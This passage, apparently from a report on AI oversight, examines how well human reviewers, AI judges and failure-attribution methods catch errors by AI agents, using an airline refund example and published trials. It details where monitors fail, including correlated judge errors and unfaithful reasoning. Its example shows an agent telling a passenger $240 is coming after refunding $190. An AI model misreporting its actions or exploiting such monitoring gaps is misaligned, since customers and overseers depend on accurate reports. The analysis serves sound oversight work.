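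Outsiders need access to the reasoning itself to check such results. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw text. An airline that builds on an OpenAI model can test whether the summaries are informative, but if a fact is missing from one, it can't tell whether the model or the summary left it out. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders the raw text and publish results for all three kinds of unfaithful reasoning, before and after the later stages of training. Comparing the two sets would show whether those stages made the reasoning less faithful.

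## Do reviewers, AI judges and investigators find the errors?

Test results, stated reasons and logs expose an agent's mistake only if a person or an AI notices it in them. Companies rely on staff to review the agent's output, AI judges to grade its traces, and human or AI investigators to look for the cause of a known failure. Researchers have measured how often each succeeds, usually on cases where they already knew the answers.

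### Professionals who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

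Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of correct first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 points lower with flawed advice, after adjustment. If that whole difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy in those cases was about 37 points lower. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

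However, the trial had no group without AI. The comparison group received correct advice on all six cases, and if that advice helped, the gap overstates the harm of bad advice.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

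The form of the advice may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis at these rates:

| Advice | Gave the same wrong diagnosis |
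|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also had the highest overall accuracy, 12.2 points above those who worked alone. So stated reasoning can help a reviewer even though it may not show what caused the answer. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones, so a few misleading cases may partly explain the high rate for ranked lists.

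Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice but also 28% of the correct advice. Because correct advice was three times as common, their overrides introduced more than twice as many errors as they removed. Accuracy would have been 75% with the AI alone, but was at most 64% with human review. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

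### Court reviewers with four minutes per case

Human review can also fail without any AI involved. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the debtor doesn't respond, a US court can grant a default judgment, but its staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examined 92 randomly chosen requests and found that the court had rejected none of them, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as an expired time limit for suing.

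Worledge and colleagues then built a specialised assistant that assesses each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the case file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, gave them up to ten minutes per case, and let a randomly chosen half use the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
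|---|---|---|
| Rejected cases that should have failed | 73% | 82% |
| Wrongly rejected valid cases | 18% | 9% |
| Noticed that the creditor asked for too much | 61% | 94% |

The first row is weak evidence because it rests on 11 reviews of defective cases and the difference is one review. The third row rests on 18. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly.

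These students coped with wrong advice better than the physicians in Pakistan seem to have, perhaps because the students could quickly check it against a highlighted sentence, while a physician has no such sentence to check a diagnosis against. Reading a highlighted sentence that contains the date of the last payment takes much less time than finding that date in a case file, which averages 55 pages.

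### Invented citations in court

Lawyers can check a citation by looking it up, yet invented citations keep reaching the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of such cases. It listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) put the total at more than 2,000 in mid-November and noted that most cases involve people representing themselves.

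These numbers can't give an error rate because the number of filings that used AI is unknown and Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. If a million filings had used AI, 2,184 would be about 0.2% of them. If courts had also noticed only one in ten of the faulty filings, the true rate would be about 2.2%.

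Counts from different trackers aren't comparable either. A British tracker that reached 100 cases in October includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The database is better evidence about reviewers. In nearly every case, the person who filed the document missed the fabrication or never looked for it, and an opponent or the court found it later.

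### AI judges

An airline can't pay people to read every trace, so it may use an AI judge. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four small language models as judges of compliance. They assessed 49 chatbot replies on privacy, human oversight, manipulation, transparency and resistance to malicious instructions. Each model answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether the reply acknowledged its limitations.

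The judges agreed with the answer key on 51.5% to 69.1% of the questions, averaged over three question orders; random guessing would give 50%. Reordering the same four questions lowered the best judge's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. Judges sometimes wrote a reason that correctly described a violation and then marked the reply as compliant. The worst judge's reasons almost always matched its verdicts, so a supervisor who only checked whether its explanations made sense would have thought it reliable.

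These figures are preliminary. Dussert based the answer key on guidance from regulators and security bodies, but experts have not yet validated it. With about ten replies per topic, each topic's score could easily be off by 15 points or more. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and a leading model would probably do better. GPT-5, for example, raised few false alarms when it graded airline runs for Cao and colleagues. But the number of violations it missed is unknown, which matters more to an airline that relies on the judge to find them.

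Using several AI judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each pair. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

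The majority vote of the panel's nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing judges from different developers didn't make their errors independent, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

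Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth four to six independent votes. This estimate may be too high, because it comes from simulated panels, with labels drawn at random from a large pool. The task also differs from compliance checking, because people often disagree about whether one sentence implies another, while a missing identity check is a matter of fact. The correlation might be lower for such simple checks, but Kohli found much the same result when the judges had to choose the better of two AI answers.

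Disagreement between judges can still help a person choose which pairs to check. At least one judge disagreed on 681 pairs, and the majority was right on only 63.1% of them. These pairs contained about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. A reviewer who read only these pairs would see about 90% of the errors, but would have to read 68% of all pairs.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

After someone notices a failure, an investigator has to find out which component caused it and at which step, which researchers call failure attribution. This is hard because the first visible error may come well after the cause.

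For example, the airline might divide refunds among three agents that look up bookings, apply the fare rules and make payments. A passenger paid for her $240 ticket with $190 from her card and a $50 voucher. The policy is to return each part to its source. After verifying her identity, the agents do the following:

1. The lookup agent retrieves the booking, which shows both payments.
2. The lookup agent writes a summary for the other agents: "Flex fare, $240, paid by card."
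3. The rules agent correctly approves a full refund.
4. The payment agent asks the passenger to agree to a refund of $240 to her card, and she does.
5. The payment agent tries to refund $240 to the card.
6. The payment tool returns an error, because the amount is more than the card was charged.
7. The payment agent refunds $190 instead.
8. The payment agent tells the passenger that $240 is on its way.

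The passenger complains about the message in step 8, but correcting it would not return her missing $50. The error began in step 2, where the summary left out the voucher. The summary looks fine unless the investigator compares it with the booking.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause in this way. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the same run after someone corrects agent *i*'s action at step *t* and adjusts the later steps accordingly. The mistake is decisive if

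Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause. In the example, correcting step 2 would have led to the right refund. Correcting step 7 would have too, if the payment agent had responded to the error by checking the booking again. Step 2 therefore counts as the cause and the lookup agent as the agent at fault, although a sensible engineer would repair both agents.

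Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 teams of agents for a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts identified the agent and step at fault, which took them 84 hours in total. They were initially unsure about 15–30% of their answers. GPT-4o then tried three ways of reading the logs. These are its average results across both kinds of team in the benchmark, with and without access to the correct answer to the original task:

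| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half of the log with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the step was therefore barely better than guessing. In logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

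Later methods do much better. *FALAT* (2026) uses the dependencies between steps to guide its search, which would help to connect the error in step 6 with the summary in step 2. It found the right agent in 68.0% of the shorter, automatically generated logs and the right step in 46.0%. In the longer logs, which came from a team of agents that people had designed, it found the right agent in 73.0% and the right step in 29.1%, and it came within five steps of the cause in up to 53.4%. Getting that close narrows the search considerably in a log of 100 steps, but hardly at all in a refund log of eight.

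A better model alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *ReCast* (2026), the newer Qwen3.5-27B read logs one step at a time and found the cause in 17% to 32% of cases, depending on the set of logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones when simply asked for the failing step.

Some apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers, such as blaming step 7 in the example, which would score zero under the original definition. Newer benchmarks address this. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several perspectives on a failure, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some logs in Who&When's successor have more than one acceptable answer.

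The results are more useful when taken together. Across all the failures of the human-designed team, each of the three original methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault. The airline could use this to decide which agent to repair first, but it would need a person to find out what happened to one passenger's $50.

### What happens when one checker relies on another

Reviewers, AI judges and investigators miss different things. Human reviewers tend to miss plausible errors when they can already see the AI's answer, and AI judges tend to miss the same errors as each other. Investigators often find a symptom instead of the cause, and they only see failures that someone has reported.

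An error missed at one stage doesn't reach the next, so the losses add up. Suppose the airline's agents break the policy in 100 refunds and an AI judge flags 70 of them. Staff review the flags and wrongly dismiss one in five, which leaves 56. If an automated investigator finds the step where the agent went wrong in 46% of those, the airline learns the cause of about 26 of the 100 violations. A better investigator could raise that to 56 at most.

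AI judges can also support human reviewers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of these contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The models' ratings might also work less well on errors that an AI makes naturally, because other models are more likely to make the same ones.

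In the default-judgment study, students who used the assistant were more accurate on six of the seven requirements than either unaided students or the assistant alone. This suggests that the students and the assistant made different mistakes, but the advantage over the assistant alone was small and could be due to chance.

This benefit can disappear when reviewers see the AI's answer before judging a case themselves. A common plan is to let the AI decide the easy cases and send the uncertain ones to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their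 own view.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways for AI to help people check factual claims. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found improved their accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. No other form of help in the study did both. The airline could therefore show its reviewers the booking and the fare rule first, and reveal the agent's decision only after they had recorded their own.

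### What a deployer would need to measure

The published figures come from other tasks, so the airline would have to test its own checkers. The most direct way is to plant known faults, such as a missing identity check or a wrong amount, in copies of real traces and mix them with correct traces. An agreement rate like the 91% in Utah's pilot can't replace this test.

Reviewers should work at their normal speed and not know which traces contain planted faults. If they found 90 of 100 planted faults, the airline could be 95% confident that they catch between about 83% and 94% of such faults. It would need a separate figure for each serious type of fault, since reviewers might notice nearly every wrong amount but hardly any missing identity checks.

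When violations are rare, false alarms matter as much as missed violations. Suppose 1% of 10,000 refunds break the policy, and an AI judge catches 80% of the violations but wrongly flags 5% of the correct refunds. It will flag 80 violations and 495 correct refunds, so about six in seven flags will be false. Staff who see this daily may start to dismiss flags without reading them. The airline should plant faults among the flagged cases as well, and repeat the test after staff have used the system for some months.

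Before using two checkers together, the airline should give both the same planted faults and count how many both miss, because separate tests don't show how much their misses overlap. The airline also needs a person to check a random sample of real refunds that both checkers cleared, because planted faults cover only the kinds of mistake someone has thought of.

The airline can test whether the cause an investigator proposes is the real one. It would restore the run to the step the investigator blamed, correct that step and let the agents continue. Since agents vary from run to run, one success proves little. If 18 of 20 runs succeed with a corrected summary in step 2 and only three of 20 succeed with the original, the airline has good evidence that the summary caused the failure. The test requires logs of the agents' instructions, memory and tool results at that step, and a test copy of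 the payment system.
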